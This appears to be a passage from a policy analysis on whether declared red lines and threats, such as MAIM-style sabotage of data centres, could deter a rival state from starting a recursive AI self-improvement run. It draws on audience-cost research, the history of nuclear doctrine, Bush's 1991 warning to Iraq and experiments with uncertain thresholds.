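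A replication run in the summer of 2021, *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022), again found that people punish a leader who backs out of a threat. It also tested how people respond to a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Respondents supported that leader no less than one who had been consistent. If this holds more widely, domestic opinion helps to enforce threats but not assurances. A president who promised to leave supervised AI research alone and then attacked it would lose little support at home, so the rival would need some other reason to trust the promise. The original experiment, published in 2015, did find that people punish a leader for breaking a promise to stay out, so the point is not settled.

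Chinese leaders do not face elections, but colleagues in the ruling elite can still punish them for backing down if they have the power to do so. Foreign governments also have to be able to see that risk, which is harder with a closed leadership. In *Can China Back Down?* (2017/18), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston ran a survey experiment with the Chinese public about an imaginary military crisis over islands that both China and Japan claim. They varied how the government justified not using force, and found that some justifications reduced public disapproval, such as China's peaceful identity or the harm a war would do to economic development.

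If Beijing can explain a retreat to its public, crises become easier to end, but Chinese threats become weaker. American officials who know this have less reason to think that a public declaration has committed Beijing to act. American presidents can justify backing down in similar ways. In another survey experiment, by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information that made backing down sensible. AI constantly produces new information, so a leader who wanted to drop a threshold could easily say that the latest models had turned out to be less dangerous than feared.

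### Doubts from real crises

Surveys show respondents the broken threat directly, which real news coverage may not do. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises after 1945 and found hardly any evidence of them, although they sought out cases that should have favoured the theory. The Suez crisis of 1956 was the clearest such case because it involved an open ultimatum, but the public at home did not punish its leaders for backing down.

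Snyder and Borghard give several reasons. Leaders usually avoid threats that would commit them, preferring warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" that leave room to retreat. Voters care more about whether a policy is wise than about whether it matches an earlier statement. They also care about national honour, but a leader can lose honour by giving way even without having made a threat. Authoritarian governments that receive threats from democracies do not seem to reason about audience costs. They tend to see the other country as a single actor with a fixed character, not as a leader worried about voters.

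This last objection is probably the most serious for an American declaration aimed at Beijing. An audience cost affects a rival's decision only if the rival notices it. Most American voters have never heard of a recursion, yet Chinese analysts would have to judge how angry those voters would be if the president promised to stop one and then ignored it.

Defenders of the theory can reply that leaders who would be punished heavily for bluffing do not bluff, so the largest audience costs never appear in the record. Snyder and Borghard think this goes too far, since some leaders do fail to carry out their threats and historians can study what happened to them. They also argue that the theory sometimes gets the order of events wrong. In 1898 Britain faced France over Fashoda, a post on the upper Nile. When the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published the hard-line diplomatic correspondence, the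 public was already furious with France and cabinet colleagues were pressing him to be tougher than he wanted to be. The pressure on him therefore came before publication, even though publishing looks like a leader deliberately making it harder for himself to back down.

Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) goes further and questions whether a record of broken promises matters much. Press examined how governments judged their opponents' threats in the crises before the Second World War, over Berlin around 1960, and over Soviet missiles in Cuba. These governments mostly asked whether the opponent had the power to carry out the threat and enough at stake to want to. Hitler's generals, for example, worried about British and French power even though both countries had repeatedly backed down.

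If Press is right, American officials would estimate the 0.7 in the example mainly from what China could do and what it stood to lose. But what China would lose from an American recursion is less obvious than what it would lose from an invasion. With a declaration, Beijing could inform Washington that it considers a recursion a threat to its survival, which American officials might not otherwise believe. The declaration would then matter more for what it revealed about Chinese interests than for any embarrassment Xi would suffer by ignoring it. A bluffer could claim the same interests, so the declaration would be more credible if it fitted other evidence, such as military spending or what Chinese officials told one another.

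### Hidden programmes

All this assumes that the declaring state attacks only when it has found a violation, but it may also attack after finding none, because it does not trust the result. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model this problem in *Known Unknowns* (2014). One state decides whether to develop weapons that would shift the balance of power, and another decides whether to start a preventive war before the weapons are ready.

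If the second state can see everything its rival does, there is peace, because the rival knows that any programme large enough to justify a war would be attacked and does not start one. If the rival can hide the work, it may be tempted to finish in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its compliance cannot be certain, because the second state would then have no reason to attack without evidence, and cheating would be safe. In equilibrium, some hidden programmes go ahead and some preventive wars are fought against states that were not arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate the model with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

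The same thing could happen to an American company that had really stopped. Suppose China thinks there is an even chance of a secret recursion, that its spies would find one 80 per cent of the time, and that they never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that a recursion exists falls from one in two to one in six. Suppose also that a successful recursion would do China 100 units of harm and that an attack would reliably prevent it. China's expected harm from waiting is then about 17 units. If attacking would do China 30 units of harm, it will wait. If attacking would do only 10, it will strike, even though there is a five in six chance that no recursion exists.

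Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that are not arming. This is a problem for deterrence over AI. Covert sabotage is less risky for the attacker than bombing, so a threat to use it is easier to believe. But a state that can attack at little risk can also do so on weak evidence, which makes its promise to spare a compliant rival less credible. Better detection is one of the few things that would make both the threat and the promise more credible.

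### Whether the sabotage would work

RAND researchers have criticized MAIM mainly because they think neither the United States nor China could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which restates an earlier critique written with two colleagues, Mazarr argues that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

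Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a government could put its data centres underground or spread training over many sites. Companies could also rebuild what they lost. In the example, such measures reduce the 0.9 chance that an attack works, and at 0.65 no amount of willingness to attack would be enough. A declaration might even prompt these measures, since an open threat against data centres gives their owners a reason to protect them.

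Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI is very exposed. The leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is poor, they write, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and make a company less competitive. They also reject the idea that a recursion would be over before anyone could respond, because most projections allow months or years between its start and superintelligence.

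The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Crippling a whole country's AI industry might well require hitting hundreds of targets, but interrupting one recursion could require hitting only a few, if the chips were concentrated and the attacker knew where they were. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now* (Balents, 2026) calls Iran's strikes in the Gulf the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history, but those sites were close to Iran and outside the territory of a nuclear power, unlike data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

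Even a successful attack might only cause a delay. MIRI points out that developers can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier saved copy. It estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, and both carried on more slowly.

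A threat of sabotage may not deter a rival if the sabotage would only delay its project. If a sabotaged project could recover and still be worth 40 to the United States, carrying on would beat stopping, which is worth 20, however likely an attack was. The original RAND critique made a related point, that halting a programme is about as bad for a state as losing it to an attack. A state that expects to lose the programme either way may as well carry on in case the attack fails.

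Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to everyone else. It might also choose less risky methods than a recursion. This is a reasonable defence of making threats, but it sets a lower standard than deterrence, since a rival that races more slowly behind better defences has not been deterred. Hendrycks and Khoja also do not believe a state would race whatever the consequences if it expected a robust response.

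The attacker also has to consider how the victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja instead cite American nuclear threats of this kind as evidence that vague threats work, because no rival has taken down the American power grid. But if those threats protect the grid, they may also protect the power plants that feed data centres, which are among the targets on MAIM's escalation ladder. In the example, this risk of retaliation would lower China's willingness to attack, and a declaration would have to overcome that reduction.

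RAND's alternative is to make such attacks pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive them, and Mazarr recommends dispersing, concealing and defending its parts. Both proposals conflict directly with MAIM's advice not to fortify data centres. Mazarr also wants the United States and China to commit formally not to preempt each other's AI progress. This goes well beyond the assurance in the invented declaration, because it would protect a recursion as well as supervised research. Mazarr is willing to give up the threat because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could gain control of the other. He concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for such promises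 to solve the problem on their own.

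## What declared nuclear doctrines achieved

Since the 1950s, nuclear-armed states have declared when they would use their weapons and when they would not. These declarations are the closest available test of whether declarations about using force change a rival's conduct. The results are hard to interpret because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a rival that held back may never have intended to attack. The most useful evidence comes from archives, captured recordings and the few occasions when someone did what a declaration had warned against.

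### Massive retaliation, 1954

Dulles announced massive retaliation in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy* (1954), a speech largely about money. He wanted "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost." American security spending had passed $50 billion a year, and he put the projected budget deficits at $9 billion for 1953 and $11 billion for 1954. He argued that the country could not afford to prepare for every kind of war an enemy might choose, from the Arctic to the tropics. He compared massive retaliation to the way a town protects itself from burglars. People lock their doors but do not post a guard in every house, because burglars know the town can punish them.

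Dulles said the United States would now depend mainly on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly", by means and in places of its choosing. Many people took this as a promise of instant retaliation. TIME's *STRATEGY* reported that he protested, "In no place did I say we would retaliate instantly", and explained that the essential thing was to have the capacity. He was right about his wording, but a doctrine that he had to explain to American reporters may well confuse foreign governments too.

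Dulles was already claiming success in Korea. He said the fighting there had stopped because the other side feared the war would spread, though Stalin's death in March 1953 is another explanation. He had also warned that open aggression by the Chinese army in Indochina would have grave consequences beyond Indochina. China did not invade, but it armed the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement, which captured the French base at Dien Bien Phu four months after the speech. Dulles's opponents had won without the invasion he had threatened to answer. The National Park Service's *The Problem of Massive Retaliation* treats the crisis as evidence of the limits of relying heavily on nuclear weapons.

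In September 1954 China began shelling islands off its coast held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, and in early 1955 Washington threatened to use nuclear weapons. American officials believed that these threats had restrained Beijing. Chinese and Soviet documents that became available later cast doubt on this, as they suggest that Beijing did not want a wider war and did not abandon its aims. Beijing also had reason to doubt the threats at the time. According to the historian Matthew Jones, American officials worried that nuclear attacks on China would alienate allies and might bring in the Soviet Union. In January 1955 Mao's government decided to build its own bomb, partly because of earlier American threats.

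### Chinese and Soviet pledges of no first use

China exploded that bomb on 16 October 1964. The same day, it declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. Beijing wanted to present the bomb as a defence against nuclear blackmail, and it called for a world summit to ban nuclear weapons. The pledge also suited a country with very few bombs, which would have lost any nuclear war it started.

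For decades China's forces were consistent with its no-first-use pledge. China kept a small arsenal and stored most warheads apart from their missiles, so a surprise attack would have taken visible preparation. American officials have still doubted the pledge. In February 2020 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that he could drive a truck through it. Sceptics ask whether Beijing would keep the pledge if conventional missiles were destroying its nuclear forces, a case that some Chinese strategists have also debated. But Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel studied Chinese military writings in 2015 and concluded that China still planned only to retaliate.

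The argument has become harder to settle since then. China has built hundreds of missile silos and had about 600 warheads in 2024, according to the Pentagon. It has also worked on being able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Beijing can call such a launch retaliation, but missiles kept ready to launch within minutes could also be used to strike first.

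In June 1982, the Soviet Union also pledged unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons first, in a message from Leonid Brezhnev that his foreign minister read to the United Nations. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had larger conventional forces in Europe than NATO, which openly reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing. NATO was also preparing to install new American missiles in Western Europe, despite large protests. Moscow gave up little by making the pledge, and it made NATO look like the side that would start a nuclear war. NATO governments dismissed it as propaganda.

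After German reunification in 1990, Western researchers read the East German army's files and found Warsaw Pact plans to use nuclear weapons at the start of a war in Germany, even if NATO used only conventional weapons. The plans are strong evidence that the Soviet Union's declared policy differed from its actual policy, though they don't settle what Moscow would have done. East German officers saw only part of the Soviet war plan, and retired Soviet officers told American interviewers in the early 1990s that the General Staff had increasingly preferred to keep a European war conventional. Russia dropped the Soviet no-first-use pledge in 1993.

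In a 2024 article in *International Security*, Caitlin Talmadge, Lisa Michelini and Vipin Narang compared how rivals received the Soviet, Chinese and Indian pledges. They found that rivals believed a pledge only if relations were already fairly good or the state making it lacked the means to strike them first. This is discouraging for a state hoping to calm a hostile rival with a promise, because the rival will judge the promise by what that state could do.

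### American assurances to states without nuclear weapons

In 1978 the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against countries that had given them up under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unless they joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking the United States or its allies. Secretary of State Warren Christopher repeated the promise in April 1995, just before a conference on extending the treaty, because the United States wanted other countries to stay in it.

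The assurance soon conflicted with the American aim of deterring chemical and biological attacks. *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000) describes how intelligence agencies and the Pentagon came to regret the assurance as they worried about such weapons in Libya, Iraq and elsewhere. In 1996 American officials signed, "without any reservations", a treaty protocol that barred nuclear attacks on members of an African nuclear-weapon-free zone. They then announced that the protocol would not limit American options if a member attacked with weapons of mass destruction. Their legal argument was belligerent reprisal, which holds that one state's breach of an agreement can justify a proportionate breach by another. In December 1997 a presidential directive instructed military planners to target non-nuclear states that they suspected of having chemical or biological weapons.

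In 2010, the Obama administration limited the promise to treaty members that were complying with their non-proliferation obligations. It strengthened the promise to those countries by ruling out a nuclear attack on them even if they used chemical weapons, but reserved the right to reconsider if biological weapons became more dangerous. The Trump administration's 2018 review reserved a broader right to adjust the promise as non-nuclear threats developed, and the Biden administration repeated the basic promise in 2022.

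It is hard to show that these assurances kept any state from building a bomb, because most treaty members had other reasons not to, such as cost or an alliance with the United States. Many members have asked for decades for a legally binding version, which suggests they find the political one insufficient. The compliance condition also gives the United States a large say in which states qualify. Iran protested to the United Nations in 2010 that its exclusion amounted to a nuclear threat.

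### Russia's doctrine of November 2024

Vladimir Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. The 2020 version had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. The new one lowered the threshold to a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also treated an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both, which plainly described Ukraine and its Western backers. Putin had previewed the changes in September, while Kyiv was asking for permission to fire Western missiles deep into Russia.

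Washington gave that permission a few days before Putin signed. Ukraine fired American ATACMS missiles into Russia the day he signed, and then British Storm Shadows. Russia responded on 21 November by firing a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The doctrine also listed attacks that would disrupt Russia's nuclear forces as possible grounds for nuclear use, but Russia again did not use a nuclear weapon after Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers at its strategic air bases in June 2025.

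Russia's revised wording therefore failed to stop the conduct it was aimed at, but Russia's nuclear weapons had influenced the war. Western governments had withheld long-range missiles from Ukraine for many months, partly for fear of escalation, and they never sent their own armies to fight. That caution began well before the new doctrine and was probably due more to Russia's arsenal and what Moscow had at stake than to any particular clause. Exact wording can also mislead, because the doctrine states when Russia may consider using nuclear weapons but does not commit it to using them.

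### The warning to Iraq, January 1991

American officials have often cited the Gulf War as proof that a vague nuclear threat works. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, an American-led coalition prepared to drive it out. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons many times during his war with Iran in the 1980s, so coalition commanders thought he might use them again.

President George H. W. Bush wrote Saddam Hussein a letter dated 5 January 1991. The White House published the final text a week later in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter* (1991), after news organizations had printed an earlier version. Most of the letter demands that Iraq leave Kuwait. Near the end, Bush warns that his country "will not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons" and will not let Iraq destroy Kuwait's oil fields either. He adds that he will hold Saddam directly responsible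 for terrorism against coalition members. He writes that the American people "would demand the strongest possible response" to such acts, and that Saddam and his country would "pay a terrible price". Bush never mentions nuclear weapons and does not set different penalties for the three acts. He also says he is writing "not to threaten, but to inform".

Secretary of State James Baker took the letter to Geneva on 9 January and met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, for nearly seven hours. Aziz refused to carry the letter to Baghdad, as did the Iraqi ambassador in Washington, according to Bush's *The President's News Conference on the Persian Gulf Crisis* (1991). Baker also warned Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons on coalition forces, the American aim would become "the elimination of the current Iraqi regime". In his memoirs, Baker wrote that he also deliberately left the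 impression that a nuclear response was possible.

The threat was a bluff, since Bush had ruled out nuclear retaliation at Camp David on 24 December, even for a chemical or biological attack. He and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that they considered it "bad practice" to make threats they did not mean to carry out, but saw no point in clearing up the ambiguity. When asked about it in February, Bush said he would leave the matter to "a very fuzzy interpretation".

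Iraq fired no chemical or biological warheads at the coalition or Israel. In 1995 Aziz and other officials told UN inspectors that the American warning was the reason, and a former head of Iraqi military intelligence said Saddam had been certain the Americans would use nuclear weapons. Sagan gives reasons to distrust these accounts. Iraq stood to gain sympathy by posing as the victim of nuclear threats, and its leaders could more easily tell their generals that they had spared the nation a holocaust than admit they had feared for their own positions.

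Sagan also points out that Iraq did two of the three things Bush had warned against. Its forces set fire to oil wells across Kuwait, and Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets. Bush's letter threatened the same penalty, in the same sentence, for destroying the oil fields and for using chemical weapons, so anyone who credits it with deterring Iraq from using chemical weapons has to explain why it failed to protect the oil fields.

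Saddam's own recordings, which American troops captured after the 2003 invasion, weaken the case further. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the American report that Charles Duelfer led on Iraq's weapons programmes, prints excerpts from a meeting probably held in the second week of January 1991, around the time of the Geneva talks. Saddam asks whether germ and chemical warheads are ready, names Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities" as targets, and wants everyone prepared from the 15th, the deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait. He also arranges for someone else to give the order if he is no longer there.

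Buch and Sagan (2013), in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms*, conclude that Saddam was holding his chemical weapons back as a last resort, to deter a nuclear, chemical or biological attack on Iraq and to keep the coalition out of Baghdad. He told interrogators that he had not used them because Iraq's sovereignty was not threatened. It is unclear whether he read Bush's letter, although he could have learned its contents from the news. He claimed not to have known that Baker's threats were related to chemical weapons.

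Even if Saddam had known, the threats would have given him little reason to hold back. David Palkki, who worked with the captured records, said at a 2010 event that Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons over Kuwait whatever he did (summarized in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents*, 2010). Palkki said Saddam also believed the United States had wanted to overthrow him since the late 1970s. Baker had also threatened regime change if Iraq stayed in Kuwait. Saddam therefore had no believable assurance that holding back would spare him either of the penalties Baker had suggested.

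Historians who have used the Iraqi records disagree about how large a role deterrence played. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, found that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role in keeping Iraq from using such weapons against Israel. Palkki thought deterrence had succeeded, but for several reasons and not because of any single threat. Iraqi leaders believed that their own weapons had deterred the Americans from marching on Baghdad.

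Iraq also used chemical weapons. In March 1991, days after the ceasefire and with coalition troops still in the country, its helicopters dropped sarin bombs on Shia rebels around Karbala, though most of the bombs probably malfunctioned. Officials had rejected mustard gas because it lingers and the coalition might have detected it. They evidently feared the American reaction enough to hide the attack, but they still went ahead. Read literally, Bush's warning covered any use of chemical weapons, so Iraq did all three of the things he had warned against.

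### The commitment trap

Sagan thinks it is dangerous to believe that the bluff worked. Officials called the policy behind it "calculated ambiguity" and kept it through the 1990s, on the theory that a president could hint at nuclear retaliation and remain free to decide against it. Sagan replied that a hint deters only if it makes retaliation more likely. An enemy can estimate in advance what is at stake for the United States, how retaliation would harm American interests, how legitimate it would look, and what the president's general reputation is. A new threat should change only the audience cost of failing to act afterwards. The danger, which Sagan calls the commitment trap, is that if the enemy attacks anyway, the president may feel obliged to order a nuclear strike that nobody would have ordered without the threat.

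Suppose an enemy has a 20 per cent chance of using chemical weapons in a war, and a president who has made no nuclear threat would have a 5 per cent chance of responding with nuclear weapons. The chance of nuclear use is then 1 per cent. If a threat halves the chance of a chemical attack to 10 per cent but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 40 per cent, the chance of nuclear use rises to 4 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in general a threat makes nuclear use more likely whenever it increases the chance of a nuclear response by a larger factor than it reduces the chance of an attack.

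Sagan's main example is John F. Kennedy, who concluded in October 1962 that his vague warnings about missiles in Cuba had left him no choice but to act. Subordinates can also create this pressure. During the Gulf War a Marine general told a reporter that the response to a chemical attack would be "something terrible", and later admitted that he had made it up. In 1998 the head of US Strategic Command told reporters that under American policy nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. The actual policy left this open. Newspapers printed the stronger version, and a president might later have worried that enemies and allies had believed it.

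Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, objected that there can be no trap without a promise, and that the whole purpose of calculated ambiguity is to avoid making one. He also could not believe that an American president would make such a grave decision for the sake of reputation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on No First Use* (2009) replied that Tertrais himself relied on reputation when he warned that allies such as Japan might build their own bombs if Washington gave up its nuclear threats. Susan Martin defended calculated ambiguity in a 2001 exchange with Sagan. In his half, *Correspondence*, Sagan asked whether better deterrence was worth a greater chance of nuclear use if deterrence failed.

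The Gulf War supports Tertrais more than Sagan. Iraq burned the oil fields and sponsored terrorism, and Bush neither used nuclear weapons nor went on to Baghdad. His warning was vague enough that he could treat the war already under way as a sufficient response. But burning wells put less pressure on him than thousands of gassed soldiers would have, so the war did not really test the commitment trap. The evidence for audience costs is also weak. If leaders lose little by breaking their word, the trap puts little pressure on them to act, though the threat then adds little deterrence.

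Sagan also saw a problem for later presidents. Bush, Baker and Scowcroft all revealed in their memoirs that nuclear retaliation had been ruled out. A later president who wanted to use the same threat would have to make it more explicit to be believed, which would create a firmer commitment to carry it out. Sagan therefore wanted the United States to drop the nuclear hint and promise a devastating conventional response, which it would be willing to deliver. He accepted that this would give up some deterrence.

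### Lessons for a threshold on AI development

Sagan's advice to threaten only what one would do applies to AI with little change. Suppose Washington hinted at "the gravest consequences" if a Chinese company began a recursion, but planned nothing worse than a cyberattack. If the company went ahead, the president might feel pressure to order a missile strike instead. A threat to disable the data centre by limited means would be less frightening but safer to carry out. Stray remarks would be at least as hard to control as they were in the 1990s, since treasury secretaries, generals and technology advisers all speak about AI in public.

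Bush's letter to Iraq threatened the same penalty for three different acts. A government that did this for recursion, the theft of model weights and AI-assisted cyberattacks would invite its rival to test the least serious of them. If the government did not respond, the rival would have some reason to doubt the threat against the other two.

Experience with no-first-use pledges applies less well to AI, because outsiders can partly check nuclear forces against a pledge. Independent analysts found China's new silos in commercial satellite pictures in 2021, and other governments could reconsider Beijing's promise accordingly. Satellite pictures can also reveal data centres, but not whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. AI has no obvious counterpart to storing warheads away from missiles, which is visible and would slow any first use.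 A promise not to begin a recursion would have to rest on inspection or trust, and the Soviet pledge gives little reason to rely on trust.

A nuclear explosion is also very hard to mistake for anything else, which helps nuclear declarations work. Conventional explosions are still sometimes suspected of being nuclear. When American aircraft blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra in January 1991, the Soviet and Israeli governments both asked Washington whether it had been a nuclear weapon, and they could get an answer quickly. By contrast, the Modern War Institute essay predicts that governments will recognize superintelligence only gradually. It cites the surprise over the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable models as a sign of how badly one country can misjudge another's progress.

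That uncertainty would weaken the commitment trap, because a leader who did not want to act could deny that the rival had crossed the line. The rival would know this and have less to fear. A leader could also come under pressure to act if opponents at home insisted that the rival had crossed the line and there was no agreed evidence to prove them wrong.

A threshold on AI development would also be tested far more often than a nuclear one, because AI companies begin new training runs all the time, whereas nuclear threats mostly concern wars that never start. Some of the ways Sagan expects credible threats to fail look especially likely here. The warning may come after the rival has decided to go ahead, or the rival may keep its project just below the line or expect to hide it. Everyone can see whether a promise not to use nuclear weapons has held, but if no recursion came to light, the declaring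 state would not know whether its rival had stopped or had concealed the work.

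## Exact thresholds or deliberate vagueness

A government that declares a threshold can be vague about the trigger, the response or both. The evidence suggests that vagueness about the trigger does more harm, because it leaves the rival guessing where it must stop.

### What each choice offers

A rival can obey an exact line because it knows which work is forbidden and is assured that other work will not be punished. Its officials can also give their companies a rule to follow. An exact line makes a bluff more politically damaging to the state that drew it, because everyone can see when a rival has crossed it.

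The drawback of an exact threshold is that the rival may treat everything below it as permitted and go right up to it, or find a way around it. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes crises as contests in which one state tries to make gains by fait accompli and the other sets red lines to prevent them. *When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers, 2022) adds that an adversary can ignore a red line altogether, which would put the declaring state in Sagan's commitment trap.

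A vague threshold gives a cautious rival reason to stay well clear of anything that might count as a violation, and it leaves the declaring state free to decide case by case. It also reveals less about what that state's spies can detect. But a rival may cross one without knowing it, and then regard the response as an unprovoked attack.

The rival may also take vagueness for reluctance. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2012) compared two American warnings to Iran. General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that if Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the United States would "take action and reopen the strait". He also said that being determined to prevent Iran from getting nuclear weapons did not necessarily mean dropping bombs. The commentary observed that the administration threatened force plainly when it wanted to, and an official in Tehran could have noticed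 this too.

### A line on a capability index

In a hypothetical example, a rival's AI project could reach 160 on a capability index, and each point is worth 1 to the rival if nobody interferes. If the declaring state responds, the rival loses the whole project and a further 50. If that state draws an exact line at 100 and is certain to respond when the rival crosses it, the rival stops at 100.

Now let the rival believe that the line is equally likely to lie anywhere from 60 to 140. If it builds to a level x in that range, the chance that it has crossed the line is (x − 60)/80. If q is the chance that the declaring state responds to a crossing, the project is worth on average

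x − q(x + 50)(x − 60)/80

When a response is certain, the first point above 60 gains the rival 1 but adds a one-in-80 chance of losing about 110, an average loss of 1.4. The rival therefore stops at 60, which is 40 points lower than it would stop if the threshold were exact.

When the chance of a response is only 50 per cent, the expected loss from that first point is about 0.7, so the rival carries on. It has more to lose as it climbs, and it stops at 85. By then there is a 31 per cent chance that it has crossed the line and about a 16 per cent chance of a clash that neither side planned.

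| Chance of a response | Exact line at 100 | Vague line, 60 to 140 | Chance of a clash over the vague line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Rival stops at 100 | Rival stops at 60 | 0 |
| 60% | Stops at 100 | Stops at about 72 | 9% |
| 50% | Stops at 100 | Stops at 85 | 16% |
| 40% | Stops at 100 | Goes on to 160 | 40% |
| 25% | Goes on to 160 | Goes on to 160 | 25% |

The exact line deters a rival as long as the chance of a response is at least about 29 per cent, while the vague line requires a chance of about 44 per cent. A rival facing the exact line can safely keep 100 points and would risk all of them by going further. Under the vague line it can safely keep only 60, so it has less to lose by going further. A state whose threats are only half believed therefore needs exactness more than one whose threats are readily believed.

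Beyond a certain point, widening the vague range makes the rival less cautious. If the chance of a response is 50 per cent and the line lies between 70 and 130, the rival stops at 70. If the range widens to between 60 and 140, the rival goes up to 85, because each further step is less likely to be the one that crosses the line.

The declaring state could instead draw an exact line at 60. In this example, that line would deter the rival even with a 50 per cent chance of a response, and nobody would cross it by mistake. Vagueness helps only a state that would not fight over 61 but wants its rival to worry that it might. The rival can work this out, which is one reason it might put the chance of a response well below 100 per cent.

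This assumes a rival that bases its decisions on the average expected outcome. Under a vague threshold, a more fearful rival would stop sooner and a more desperate one later.

### Doubt about weapons

The best-known formal argument for ambiguity, in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008), concerns a different kind of doubt. In the model, a big power must decide whether to attack a small one without knowing whether the small power has built advanced weapons. The small power can settle the question by admitting inspectors, who never make mistakes.

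The big power may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks only if the small power seems weak enough. If inspectors reveal everything, the opportunist attacks whenever they find no weapons, so the small power has a strong reason to arm. If the small power keeps inspectors out, the opportunist may hold back because the weapons might exist. This doubt already gives the small power some protection, so it gains less by arming. Under some conditions both countries are better off without inspections, although opportunists sometimes attack a country that turns out to be armed.

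The big power can also send a message before the small power decides whether to arm. In one equilibrium, this message is either conciliatory or tough, and the tough one amounts to a demand for inspection. Opportunists send the tough message because they want the information, while hawks and doves send the conciliatory one because they have already made up their minds. The tough message always makes the small power more likely to arm.

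Baliga and Sjöström give Saddam Hussein's Iraq as one example. In the late 1990s it no longer had weapons of mass destruction, but Saddam rejected a suggestion that he remove all doubt about this because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies.

This model gives little support to Hendrycks and Khoja's case for vague AI thresholds, because its uncertainty is about what the weaker side has, not where the stronger side's line lies. Doubt about an AI project could also provoke an attack instead of preventing one, since an advanced project invites sabotage under MAIM, whereas in the model a state invites attack by having no weapons. The model is relevant to inspection, though, which an exact threshold usually requires. A country that is behind in AI may fear that inspectors would expose how far behind it is, which would give it a reason to race.

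### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

Economists have tested how people behave near a threshold when they do not know where it is. The experiments are about climate change, but the players did not always know that, and the games have the general form of a group trying to avoid danger.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which 400 students played in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players announced a target for the group and pledges for themselves, none of which were binding.

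When the players knew that the threshold was 150, eight groups out of ten avoided the loss. Making the size of the loss uncertain had no significant effect. When the players knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But cooperation collapsed when the loss was fixed and the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200. Groups then bought 77 chips on average, and only one of the ten had any chance of avoiding the loss, a chance of 7 per cent. Most players also bought less than they had pledged.

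Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then varied the width of the uncertain range in an experiment with 500 students, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. With an exact threshold of 150, eight out of ten groups again avoided the loss. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups were certain to avoid it and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of doing so. With a range of 140 to 160, all ten groups failed.

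The change is sudden because, when a group is aiming for the top of the range, cheating becomes profitable once the range is wider than 15.8 chips. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, after giving up the five cents it would have paid. With a range ten chips wide, the missing chip adds a 10 per cent chance of losing €15, or €1.50 on average, so cheating loses money. With a range 20 chips wide, it adds a 5 per cent chance, or €0.75 on average, so cheating is profitable. A rival becomes bolder for much the same reason when the range on the capability index widens.

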